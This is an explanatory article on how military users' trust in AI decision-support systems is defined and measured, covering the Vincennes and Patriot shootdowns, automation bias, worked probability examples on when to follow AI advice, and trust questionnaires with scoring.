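# Trust in AI decision support among military users: how it is measured and how it shapes the use of AI advice

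## What trust in a decision aid means for military users

An AI decision support system is software that uses AI to offer an assessment or recommendation, which a person may accept or reject. In armed forces, these systems suggest what an object on a screen is, where a threat lies or which course of action a staff should take. Trust here is the user's attitude that the system will help in a situation where its failure could harm the user. Researchers have studied trust in machines since the 1980s, and armed forces want to measure it because officers can get people killed by believing a poor system or ignoring a good one.

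### The Vincennes and Patriot cases

Much of the military discussion goes back to two air-defence systems that predate today's AI: Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system, and Patriot, the US Army's ground-based missile system. On 3 July 1988, during a gunfight with Iranian small boats in the Persian Gulf, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus with some 290 people on board. The official inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered. The tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily to 13,500 feet and transmitting only a Mode III transponder code, which both civil and military aircraft use. But the crew told the captain that an F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship and gaining speed.

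The F-14 label came from a separate readout that the sailor responsible for identification used to query the contact. The sailor left the readout's range gate on the airfield for almost 90 seconds, so the military code it showed, which the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s, probably came from another aircraft on the ground. The reported descent is harder to explain, because the console of the man who reported it would have shown a climb. Investigators thought stress may have led him to unconsciously fit the data to the attack he expected. The captain's air-warfare adviser could have read the altitude on his own console but did not. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had found reliable.

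Summaries of the case differ on what Aegis displayed. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. The inquiry does not support that version. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that the sensors gave no clear sign that this one was not an F-14. (Crowe's own first public account was wrong too. As the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* set out, he had described the plane as diving and outside its air corridor.)

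Aegis did have the correct altitude and transponder code. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that a captain who used the system's data alone might not have fired. His superiors disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crowe thought it probably did not settle the decision, while General George Crist of US Central Command thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. In the Vincennes case, the decision-makers did not consult the correct data. This is only loosely a case of rejected advice, because Aegis had not advised them on what the aircraft was.

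On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait acted on a wrong classification by its software and shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how this happened. Patriot's software classified a track by its flight profile and other signs, such as the lack of a reply to an electronic friend-or-foe query. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were very broad because they covered models from all over the world. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent, and its transponder did not reply, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit did not show. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The US Army had trained them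 to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track.

The crew had followed their rules of engagement, and US Central Command found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In the second Patriot case, on 2 April, two batteries misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as an Iraqi missile, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. Soldiers had also violated standard launch procedures, the NBC News story *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported, so obedience to the system cannot fully explain that shootdown.

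Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army Research Laboratory review, counted 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the Iraq campaign. Two of them, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. Operational tests had already exposed the misclassification problem, but operator training never covered it. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, noted that Patriot's largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks, whereas in Iraq there were nine missile engagements among some 41,000 coalition sorties. Patriot did well against the nine missiles, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. It was thus good at stopping missiles but much less good at telling friendly aircraft from missiles, so a soldier asked whether he trusted "Patriot" could reasonably have answered either yes or no.

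### What the systems do and who uses them

Newer systems do far more than classify radar tracks. Kahn and colleagues list situational awareness, detecting and predicting patterns, and generating courses of action. In practice, that means telling friendly forces from enemy forces, routing units, allocating supplies, collecting intelligence and deciding which casualties need care first. Ukraine's Delta combines battlefield sensor data so that users can query it in one place. Israel's Gospel and Lavender generated targeting recommendations in Gaza. The American Maven Smart System combines computer vision with data from many sources to find targets. Using Maven, twenty people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand people in the Iraq war. US Central Command reportedly used the system extensively in the 2026 war against Iran.

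Military users receive a decision aid's suggestions in different roles. An operator at a console sees the output directly and may have a minute to respond. An analyst has longer and can usually compare the output with the underlying image or signal. A staff officer weighs one proposed course of action against others, and a commander approves or refuses what the staff brings. Commanders may hardly use the system themselves. The captain of the Vincennes, for example, did not usually read his own console because he thought his operators were better trained to do it. If a commander in that position reports high trust in "the system", he or she may mostly be describing trust in the people who relay its output. A measurement therefore has to specify whose trust it covers and in which function.

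### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Suppose an imagery tool flags possible missile launchers for an analyst, and 90% of its flags are right in open desert but only 50% in towns. These figures are a large part of the tool's trustworthiness, meaning how far it deserves trust for a given task and setting. The analyst's trust is her belief that the tool will help her find launchers before they fire. Reliance is how she acts on the tool's advice, such as forwarding a flag to the targeting staff without opening the image. Checking the image or discarding the flag would also be choices about reliance.

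Any of these can change while the others stay the same. The analyst may distrust the tool but forward the flag anyway, because two hundred images are waiting and her superior wants an answer in ten minutes. She may trust it but still open every image, because standing orders require it. A software update she hasn't heard about may halve the tool's errors, making it more trustworthy without changing her attitude or habits.

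Likewise, the fact that the Patriot crew fired on the Tornado does not show how much they trusted the system. Their training, the rules of engagement and the fear of an incoming missile also gave them reasons to fire.

### Calibrated trust, automation bias and algorithm aversion

Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's actual reliability on the task. If a tool is more reliable in the desert than in towns, an analyst with calibrated trust expects clearly more from it in the desert. A single trust score, however high, cannot show calibration, so an evaluator needs to measure both her trust and the tool's hit rate on the same task, under at least two conditions in which the hit rate differs.

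Automation bias is relying on automated advice more than its reliability warrants. It produces two kinds of error, a distinction Kahn and colleagues take from earlier research. In an error of commission, the user acts on wrong advice, as the Tornado's attackers did. In an error of omission, the user fails to act because the system gave no alert, as when the analyst passes over a launcher in plain view because the tool drew no box around it. Omissions leave little trace in ordinary records, so a test has to include targets that the tool misses.

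By that definition, reliance on an aid is biased only when it exceeds what is warranted. An analyst who forwards a hundred desert flags will forward about ten wrong ones, but if she had no time or means to check them, those ten errors are not evidence of bias. Hawley likewise defines automation bias as *unwarranted* over-reliance. He traces its roots in the Patriot units to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier, and by his account the operators did what the Army had taught them to do. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more of these errors with constantly very accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied, so a better system can leave its users less prepared for its failures.

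Algorithm aversion is the rejection of algorithmic advice that is good enough to follow. The analyst shows it if she starts discarding desert flags after one embarrassing false alarm. Kahn and colleagues argue that strong automation bias rules out aversion, although a lack of bias does not imply aversion. That seems right for a single task, but one person can show both across tasks. The analyst might accept the poor flags from towns and reject the good ones from the desert. Her average acceptance rate would then look sensible, which is a reason to report results separately for each condition.

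### The dispute over the concept

In a 2004 review that much later work builds on, the human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Attitudes can't be observed directly, so researchers who use this definition have to ask people about their trust, usually with an existing questionnaire, and record their behaviour separately. This lets them see when trust and behaviour differ, as when an analyst forwards flags she distrusts. But the answers depend on what people are willing to report, and a junior soldier may well give the one the commander seems to want.

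Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, defines trust as a person's decision to use a technology because she expects it to work dependably. He chose this definition partly because an experiment can test it and partly because it resembles the one the US Department of Defense uses. An evaluator who adopts it would study which systems officers would use and under what conditions. But the definition barely distinguishes trust from reliance, and Lushenko acknowledges that what he calls trust may be reliance or over-reliance. His evidence comes from a conjoint survey, in which officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges judged descriptions of systems whose features varied. The survey recorded what officers said about hypothetical systems rather than their decisions to use real ones.

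Lushenko notes that some scholars use "calibrated trust" for the decision he describes. Used this way, the term need not imply a comparison with the system's measured reliability.

Other writers doubt that "trust" is the right word for a tool. *A Relational Approach to Trust-Building*, an Alan Turing Institute paper by Barrett-Taylor and Byrne, summarizes the main arguments. The philosopher Annette Baier held that trusting someone means relying on both their competence and their willingness to look after what one cares about. Relying on an object can therefore lead to disappointment but not betrayal. Joanna Bryson, who works on AI ethics, concludes that nobody can or should need to trust current AI, because trust holds between peers. She thinks the institution that built the machine should be scrutinized instead. Barrett-Taylor and Byrne still speak of trust, but they apply it to the people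 behind a tool. In their example, a parachutist relies on the canopy because she trusts the people who made, maintained and packed it.

On this view, a measure of trust should also cover trust in the developer, the unit that tested the system and the instructors who taught it. The Patriot record gives this advice some support, because the crews' confidence rested on training that left out known faults. Barrett-Taylor and Byrne also take up the ethicist Karoline Reinhardt's complaint that AI guidelines mostly treat a lack of trust as something to overcome. If evaluators count every rise in trust as a success, they assume that the system deserves it.

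The philosophical objection that trust requires goodwill is a smaller problem for measurement than it first seems. Under Lee and See's definition, trust requires that a person expects help and has something to lose, so a soldier can trust a radar display without believing it has goodwill. The objection does matter for how questions are worded. Items about honesty or loyalty, borrowed from research on trust between people, have no clear meaning when applied to a track classifier, and respondents may answer them about the manufacturer or the chain of command instead.

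### Disposition, situation and experience

A trust score reflects both long-standing and recent influences. Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir's 2015 review of research on trust in automation sorts these influences into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, whatever the system, and it varies with personality, age and culture. Situational trust depends on the difficulty of the task, the workload and the risk, as well as the user's mood and confidence in their own skill. Learned trust comes from what the user knows about the particular system, first through its reputation and training, and later through watching it succeed and fail.

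An analyst using an imagery tool may be wary of machines in general, rely on this one during a busy night shift, and revise her opinion of it after seeing fifty of its flags. A questionnaire given before she first uses the tool captures her general disposition and what she has heard about it. The same questionnaire given after the fifty flags also captures her experience. If the second session falls on a quieter shift, the evaluator cannot tell whether the experience or the lighter workload changed the score. Keeping workload and stakes the same in both sessions removes that ambiguity.

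Learned trust can form with little experience of failure, as Patriot shows. Hawley describes Patriot users as emboldened by the system's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 and trained since then mainly in rote drills. The Ministry of Defence found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, but that the training had focused on generic threats rather than on identifying false alarms. Such a crew can firmly trust a system without ever having seen it raise a false alarm. Evaluators should therefore record which failures respondents have witnessed, as well as their hours at the console.

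## When an operator should follow the AI's suggestion

An operator can follow, reject or check a suggestion from an AI decision support system. Calibrated trust should help her choose, but it is hard to apply at a console without numbers. The right choice depends on how often the AI and the operator are each right, how common real targets are, how serious each kind of mistake is and how long a check takes. The worked examples use illustrative numbers that were chosen for easy arithmetic and do not describe any fielded system.

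### Disagreements between the operator and the AI

Take a choice between two labels, hostile and harmless, where both kinds of object are equally common. The AI is right with probability p and the operator with probability q, whichever label is true, and their errors are independent. They can disagree in two ways. Either the AI is right and the operator wrong, with probability p(1 − q), or the operator is right and the AI wrong, with probability q(1 − p). The chance that the AI is right, given that they disagree, is therefore

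p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

If the AI is right 90% of the time (p = 0.9) and the operator 70% (q = 0.7), they disagree on 34 objects in 100. The AI is right about 27 of these and the operator about 7, so the AI is right in about 79% of disagreements. That is below its usual 90%, because an objection from a fairly competent operator is evidence that the AI is wrong. It is still well above half, so an operator who knows nothing else about the case should follow the AI's suggestion.

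If she always follows the AI, however, her accuracy will be the same as the AI's, 90%. Her own judgement can improve on that only if she recognises some of the 7 cases in which she is right and the AI is wrong. If she recognised all of them, the pair would judge 97 objects in 100 correctly, missing only the 3 that they both get wrong.

Independent errors are an optimistic assumption. Fog or a good decoy can mislead a person and a classifier alike, and an operator who sees the AI's label before she looks may adopt its mistake. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give an expression for the chance that both are wrong. It is the product of the two error rates, a × b, plus ρ√[a(1 − a)b(1 − b)], where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Applied to the same example (a = 0.3, b = 0.1), it gives these results:

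| Correlation of errors (ρ) | How often they disagree | AI right when they disagree | Both right when they agree | Highest accuracy the pair could reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 79% | 95% | 97% |
| 0.3 | 26% | 89% | 90% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 99% | 88% | 90% |

Correlated errors strengthen the case for following the AI in a disagreement, because the operator shares most of the AI's few errors and is rarely right when she objects. But agreement between them is then weaker evidence that both are right, and she has less to contribute. At the other extreme, if the two never erred on the same object, the AI would be right in 75% of disagreements, and an operator who could always tell which of them was right would never make a wrong final decision.

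People and machines seem to err differently. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had people and image classifiers label 4,800 pictures, many of them blurred by added noise. They estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers. These correlations are between underlying confidence scores, so they do not translate directly into the table's ρ, but they suggest that a classifier can offer a more independent second opinion than a colleague.

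When an operator and an AI disagree, letting the more confident one decide can be less accurate than following either one alone, even if both state well-calibrated probabilities. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved that every fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes or a no has this problem in some situations, unless the rule essentially always defers to the same party.

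Suppose the AI gives each of 100 contacts a 90% chance of being hostile, and 90 of them are. The operator disputes the AI's assessment of 12 contacts, and 9 of those 12 are harmless. The AI is then right about only a quarter of the disputed contacts, although its 90% was accurate across all 100. A less skilled operator might dispute 12 and be wrong about 11. The AI's stated confidence is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart, but a scored record of past disagreements could. Without such a record, the only safe arrangement under the theorem is for one party to decide and the other to override only when certain.

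### What an alert means when targets are rare

Most of the objects that a surveillance system examines are harmless. Imagine a detector with 90% sensitivity, so that it flags 90% of hostile objects, and 90% specificity, so that it leaves 90% of harmless ones unflagged. It watches an area where 5% of objects are hostile. Of 1,000 objects, 50 are hostile and the detector flags 45 of them, but it also flags 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Only 45 of its 140 alerts, or about 32%, are right. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the general formula, which follows from Bayes' rule:

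share of alerts that are right = sensitivity × base rate / [sensitivity × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

The base rate is the share of objects that are hostile, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that the detector flags. If half of all objects were hostile, 90% of this detector's alerts would be right, but if only 1% were hostile, about 8% of its alerts would be right.

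The detector is far more dependable when it does not flag an object. Of the 860 objects it leaves unflagged, only 5 are hostile. An operator with calibrated trust would doubt this detector's alerts but rely on it when it raises none.

Rare targets also change when an operator should follow the AI in a disagreement. Suppose p is still 0.9, q is still 0.7 and errors are still independent, but only 5% of objects are hostile. If the AI calls an object hostile and the operator calls it harmless, the AI is right only about 17% of the time. If the AI calls it harmless and the operator calls it hostile, the AI is right about 99% of the time. Even when both call an object hostile, they are right only about 53% of the time.

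Designers of military detectors often accept extra false alarms because a missed mine can sink a ship. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) reproduced this choice in an experiment with 70 people from a Canadian university, who searched sonar images for mines with a simulated aid. The aid judged 83% of the images correctly in each of two settings. In one setting it raised false alarms on 12% of the empty images and missed 22% of the mines, and in the other it raised false alarms on 24% and missed 10%.

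Half of the images contained a mine, so 87% of the alerts were right in the first setting and 79% in the second. On a stretch of seabed where only 5% of images contained a mine, the same settings would give alerts that were right about 25% and 16% of the time. An operator could not have known this from the aid's overall accuracy of 83%. Knocton and colleagues cite earlier research in which people complied less with alerts as the share of correct ones fell.

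### When mistakes have unequal costs

An operator may be right to hold fire on an object that is probably hostile. Suppose a wrongful strike is 20 times as bad as a missed target. If P is the probability that the object is hostile, striking has an expected loss of 20 × (1 − P) and holding fire has an expected loss of P. Striking is better only when P is above 20/21, or about 95%. The threshold would fall to 83% if a wrongful strike were 5 times as bad, and to 50% if the two mistakes were equally bad.

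An alert that is right 32% of the time falls far short of 95%. If the operator can consult more sensors, each as accurate as the first and with independent errors, a second hostile reading raises the probability to 81% and a third to about 97%. She therefore needs hostile readings from three sensors. Three readings from the same sensor would not be enough, because whatever caused one false reading would probably cause another.

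How harmful a missed threat is compared with a false alarm depends on the situation. The Patriot crew in the Tornado case could have died if they missed a real missile, so firing made sense at a lower probability that the alert was right. But missiles were rare in that campaign, so each missile alert was less likely to be right.

The 95% figure is not a legal standard. Rules of engagement require positive identification, which a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog describes as reasonable certainty that the target is legitimate. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) object to treating the required certainty as a single threshold, partly because targeting does not work that way in practice.

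A strict threshold also has a military disadvantage. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) shows this with an invented case. In it, people or objects that match every feature of a target profile are real targets 99% of the time, but only half of the real targets match every feature. A commander who insists on a full match will miss half of the real targets, but relaxing the requirement will put more civilians at risk.

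### When a check is worth the time

A check makes sense when it should prevent more loss than the delay causes. Its value can be measured in missed targets, with a wrongful strike still counting as 20. A check that always gives the right answer is worth at most the expected loss from acting without it. At a 32% probability that the object is hostile, the operator would otherwise hold fire, with an expected loss of 0.32 missed targets, so the check is worth up to that much. Near the 95% threshold, where striking and holding fire are about equally bad, it is worth up to 0.95. At 99.9%, she would otherwise strike, with an expected loss of 0.02, so only a very quick check would be worthwhile.

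Real checks can be wrong. Suppose the operator can consult only one more sensor, again with 90% sensitivity and specificity. A hostile reading would raise her estimate from 32% to 81%, which is still below the threshold. She would hold fire whatever the sensor showed, so this check alone has no value.

When she puts the probability that the target is hostile at 81%, the same check determines whether she strikes. A hostile reading raises the probability to 97% and she strikes, while a harmless reading lowers it to 32% and she holds. The check reduces her expected loss from 0.81 to 0.46, so it is worth up to 0.35 of a missed target. If waiting for it gives the target a one-in-ten chance of escaping, the delay adds at most about 0.08 to her expected loss, so she should wait.

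Wolf interprets the law of armed conflict similarly. States must take every feasible precaution to verify a target, and a precaution is feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantage, including lost time. The case for a measure that halves the number of false positives is therefore stronger when 2 in 10 proposed targets are wrong than when 1 in 100 is.

The check must also be able to catch the errors that matter. Wolf's main example is a report in *+972 Magazine* about Israel's Lavender system, whose accuracy is in dispute. According to the report, operators confirmed only that a proposed target was male. This check could catch the system wrongly picking a woman, but not a civilian man.

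### When users stop checking

Each check that finds no problem makes the next one seem less worthwhile. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) treat trust as a decision to check less often. In their mathematical model, users deal repeatedly with developers who supply either safe or unsafe AI, and each check reduces the user's payoff. One strategy is to check every round until the product has proved safe three times in a row, then check only a quarter of the time, and return to checking every round after a bad result. With a safe product, this strategy cuts the number of checks over ten rounds by slightly more than half on average.

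The outcome depended heavily on the cost of checking. In one set of simulations, when the cost was low, wary users kept developers honest. At a moderate cost, the population went through cycles in which users relaxed, developers cut corners, and vigilant users came back. When the cost was high, users stopped checking, developers exploited this, and most users then abandoned the product.

An operator will check a detector less when checks take a lot of time or effort and recent results are good. Checking less does not make the detector worse, but she will be slow to notice if something else does, such as a faulty software update or a new kind of decoy. Random spot checks, even on a system with a long clean record, guard against this.

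### Average accuracy and the single case

A published accuracy figure is an average over a set of test cases, and the case on the operator's screen may differ from most of them. Suppose the analyst's imagery tool now sorts vehicles into launchers and trucks, again with 90% accuracy in the desert and 50% in towns, while she is right 70% of the time in both. If half of the images come from each setting, the tool's average is also 70%, so judging by the averages alone, she and the tool are equally likely to be right when they disagree.

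The tool is right in 79% of the desert disagreements and 30% of those in towns, by the formula for even odds and independent errors. If the analyst follows the tool in the desert and relies on her own judgment in towns, she will be right 80% of the time, more often than either would be alone. To do this, she needs separate accuracy figures for each setting. She also needs them for each sensor and task, because a tool that finds vehicles well by day may do badly with thermal images at night, or at telling one type of vehicle from another.

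In an experiment partly funded by the US Army, people made little better judgments when they saw an AI's suggestions and knew only its average accuracy. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, asked 272 people recruited online to judge whether individuals earned more than $80,000 a year, some with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. People without the AI scored 78.0%, and those who saw its suggestions and knew its average accuracy scored 79.6%, a difference that was not significant. The score rose to 82.5% when participants saw the AI's confidence in each case, and to 81.5% when they saw its accuracy on similar cases.

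This information also did some harm. The researchers had chosen the cases so that half of the AI's errors came with misleadingly high confidence figures, and participants who saw those figures followed these errors more often than those who saw only the suggestion. Case-by-case confidence figures are useful to an operator only if testing has shown that they are lower when the AI is wrong.

### Whether pairs beat the better of the two

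Many studies of decision aids compare people who have the aid with people who don't. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that this test is easy to pass when the AI is more accurate than the person, because people can follow it every time. The harder test is whether the person and the AI together are more accurate than the AI alone. In targeting, there may be legal and ethical reasons to keep a person in the decision even if the pair fails this test, but then nobody should justify this by claiming that the person improves accuracy.

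Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They reported results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations. Human–AI pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger (−0.27) on tasks that required a choice among fixed options, which most resemble target identification. Pairs beat both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two (0.46), but fell short of the AI when the AI was better (−0.54). *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction for the studies of 2022–23 alone.

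Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. The new analysis also leaves out simple classifiers and rule-based aids, so their earlier analysis is probably the better guide to a conventional target detector.

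Some pairs do beat both parties. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who made stock orders with advice from a language model did about 10% better than the better of the person and the model working separately. (Both also had suggestions from a standard optimisation program.)

Studies closer to military work are less encouraging. In the mine-hunting experiment, participants reached 84% accuracy on their own after practice and 81% to 82% with an aid that was right 83% of the time. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, found that automatic cues did not improve performance when participants were alert, although they used the cues fairly sensibly. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two simulations of decisions to kill in which the AI's feedback was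 random. Participants should have ignored it, but they did not, and their accuracy fell by about 20%.

The AI was 73% accurate in two tasks from the 2024 analysis, but people working with it outperformed it in only one. People who classified birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, less than if they had always followed it. If errors were independent, people who always knew whether to trust themselves or the AI would have scored about 95% on the birds and 88% on the reviews. Both groups therefore had plenty to gain from the AI, but only the first could tell when to rely on it. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when the AI is wrong about it. This fits the results, but the experiments did not test it directly.

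People may look less carefully when they expect an AI to be right, so a more accurate AI does not remove the problem. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read applications less closely and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. It also cites an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20–45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions.

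One way to avoid judging every suggestion is to decide in advance which cases the operator handles and which the AI handles. In the 2026 analysis, human-AI pairs that divided the work did better than those that did not, although the experiments may also have differed in other ways. With the imagery tool, the analyst would label the town images herself and see the tool's labels only for desert images. A unit can divide the work this way only if it has tested the tool and the analyst separately on both kinds of image.

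## Choosing a questionnaire to measure trust

Trust is a construct, a quality that researchers cannot observe directly and instead estimate from answers to several questionnaire items. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that counted 30 scales for trust in technology, besides many single questions. Other researchers write their own questions. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) calls this a troubling tendency among newcomers, because nobody has checked what such questions measure.

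### What to decide first

The evaluator should first decide whose trust to measure. An analyst can judge an imagery tool from her own experience, but her commander may mostly be rating the people who relay its output. If both fill in the questionnaire, the evaluator should report their scores separately.

Respondents also need to know which system the questions are about. Many items refer only to "the system", which could mean the classifier, the display or the whole targeting network. Printing the tool's name and software version at the top of the form avoids this confusion. Trust needs to be measured again after an update that changes the tool's error rate.

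It is just as important to measure trust separately for each task. The analyst should fill in the questionnaire once about images of deserts and once about images of towns, because on a single form she would have to average two different opinions of the tool.

Kohn and colleagues recommend measuring a person's general tendency to trust before any contact with the system, because the influence of that tendency fades with experience. The evaluator can measure trust in the particular system during or after use, and also measuring it beforehand gives a baseline.

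How often to measure trust depends on how quickly it may change. In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022) showed 65 military participants videos of house searches in which a drone warned of danger ahead. Participants rated their trust on a six-point scale, and the average was 4.19 after a correct warning, 2.71 after the drone missed a danger and 3.43 after its next piece of advice. A single questionnaire at the end would have missed the fall and the partial recovery.

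### The main questionnaires

| Questionnaire | Items | Sample item | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in Automation Scale | 12 | "The system is dependable" | After a trial or shift |
| Short Trust in Automation Scale | 3 | "I can trust the AI assistant" | Repeatedly, between trials |
| Human-computer trust questionnaire | 25 | "It is easy to follow what the system does" | After enough use to know how the system behaves |
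| Propensity to trust machines | 6 | "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to" | Once, before first use |
| Trust Perception Scale-HRI | 40 | "Know the difference between friend and foe" | After work with a robot |

Researchers use the Trust in Automation Scale more than any other. Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published it in 2000, after asking people how closely various words were related to trust and distrust. Respondents rate 12 statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five statements are negative, such as "I am wary of the system".

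This questionnaire is popular, but its original development was weak. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), a review by experts in human-robot interaction, found that the original paper met only 6 of 13 guidelines for developing a scale. The paper did not define trust or report any test of reliability or validity. In developing it, researchers had people rate single words, and it is unclear whether anyone tested the finished statements before publication. Later researchers have done much of the missing testing.

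The short form keeps three of the 12 items. They ask how confident respondents are in the system, how reliable they find it and how much they can trust it. McGrath and colleagues selected these items for use when answering all 12 would take too long. The score is the average of the three answers.

Maria Madsen and Shirley Gregor's human-computer trust questionnaire, also from 2000, has five items for each of five facets: perceived reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. *Supplementary Materials for “How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?”* reprints all 25. Averaging each facet separately can help an evaluator find the cause of a low score. If analysts find the tool competent but hard to understand, better training may help, whereas low marks for reliability call for a look at its error rate. Aalto University's *Human Computer trust*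 notes that nobody had reported a full validation of the questionnaire. (The similarly named Human-Computer Trust Scale, for which Beltrão and Sousa (2026) published a guide to interpreting scores, is a different instrument.)

An evaluator should not switch between questionnaires halfway through a programme. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) compared Jian's scale with one that other researchers had adapted from Madsen and Gregor's. The two were only weakly related, although both are meant to measure trust in automation. If a unit used one in spring and the other in autumn, a difference in scores would be weak evidence that trust had changed.

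Propensity scales measure dispositional trust. *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024) quotes two of the six items that Stephanie Merritt and colleagues wrote, including the negative item "For the most part I distrust machines". In the drone experiment, military participants' answers to a similar five-item scale correlated with their initial trust at 0.40 when the drone stated how certain it was and 0.28 when it did not. Propensity therefore accounted for about 16% and 8% of the variance in initial trust.

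Propensity to trust may matter even less once a system has failed. In the first study by McGrath and colleagues, its correlation with trust was between 0.41 and 0.67 when a system had performed well, but no more than 0.15 when it had performed badly. A general tendency to trust other people was mostly unrelated to trust in AI, so a questionnaire about trust between people is a poor substitute for one about trust in AI.

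In Kristin Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI, designed for robots, respondents estimate what percentage of the time a robot will fit each of 40 descriptions. Some items suit military work well, such as whether it will "meet the needs of the mission", but others are about whether it will be friendly or lifelike. The short form supposedly has 14 items, but HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024) could identify only 11 of them in Schaefer's paper. Anyone who uses the short form should list the items they included.

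### Scoring the 12-item scale

Jian and colleagues intended the five negative items to be reverse-scored. On a scale from 1 to 7, the evaluator subtracts each of these answers from 8, so that a higher number always means more trust. Suppose an analyst fills in the scale after a week with the imagery tool:

| Item | Her answer | Score for the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deceptive | 2 | 6 |
| 2. Underhanded | 1 | 7 |
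| 3. Suspicious of its intent, action or output | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Wary of it | 5 | 3 |
| 5. Harmful or injurious outcome | 2 | 6 |
| 6. Confident in it | 5 | 5 |
| 7. Provides security | 4 | 4 |
| 8. Has integrity | 4 | 4 |
| 9. Dependable | 5 | 5 |
| 10. Reliable | 5 | 5 |
| 11. Can trust it | 5 | 5 |
| 12. Familiar with it | 6 | 6 |

Her wariness rating of 5 becomes 8 − 5 = 3. The right-hand column adds up to 60, so her overall score is 60/12 = 5.0. Without the reversal, her score would have been 4.0, and greater distrust of the tool would have raised it.

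The evaluator can also calculate separate trust and distrust scores without reversing any answers. The analyst's distrust score is the average of her first five answers, 2.8, and her trust score is the average of the other seven, about 4.9.

A newcomer could get the same total of 5.0 by answering 1 to all five negative items and giving answers that add up to 25 on the other seven. His distrust score would then be 1.0 and his trust score about 3.6. He has no complaint about the tool but little confidence in it yet, while the analyst has more confidence but has also found reasons to be wary. The total does not show this difference.

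### Reliability and validity

A questionnaire is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. It can be reliable without being valid. For example, if soldiers treated every item as a test of loyalty to the unit, their answers could be very consistent without measuring their trust in the tool.

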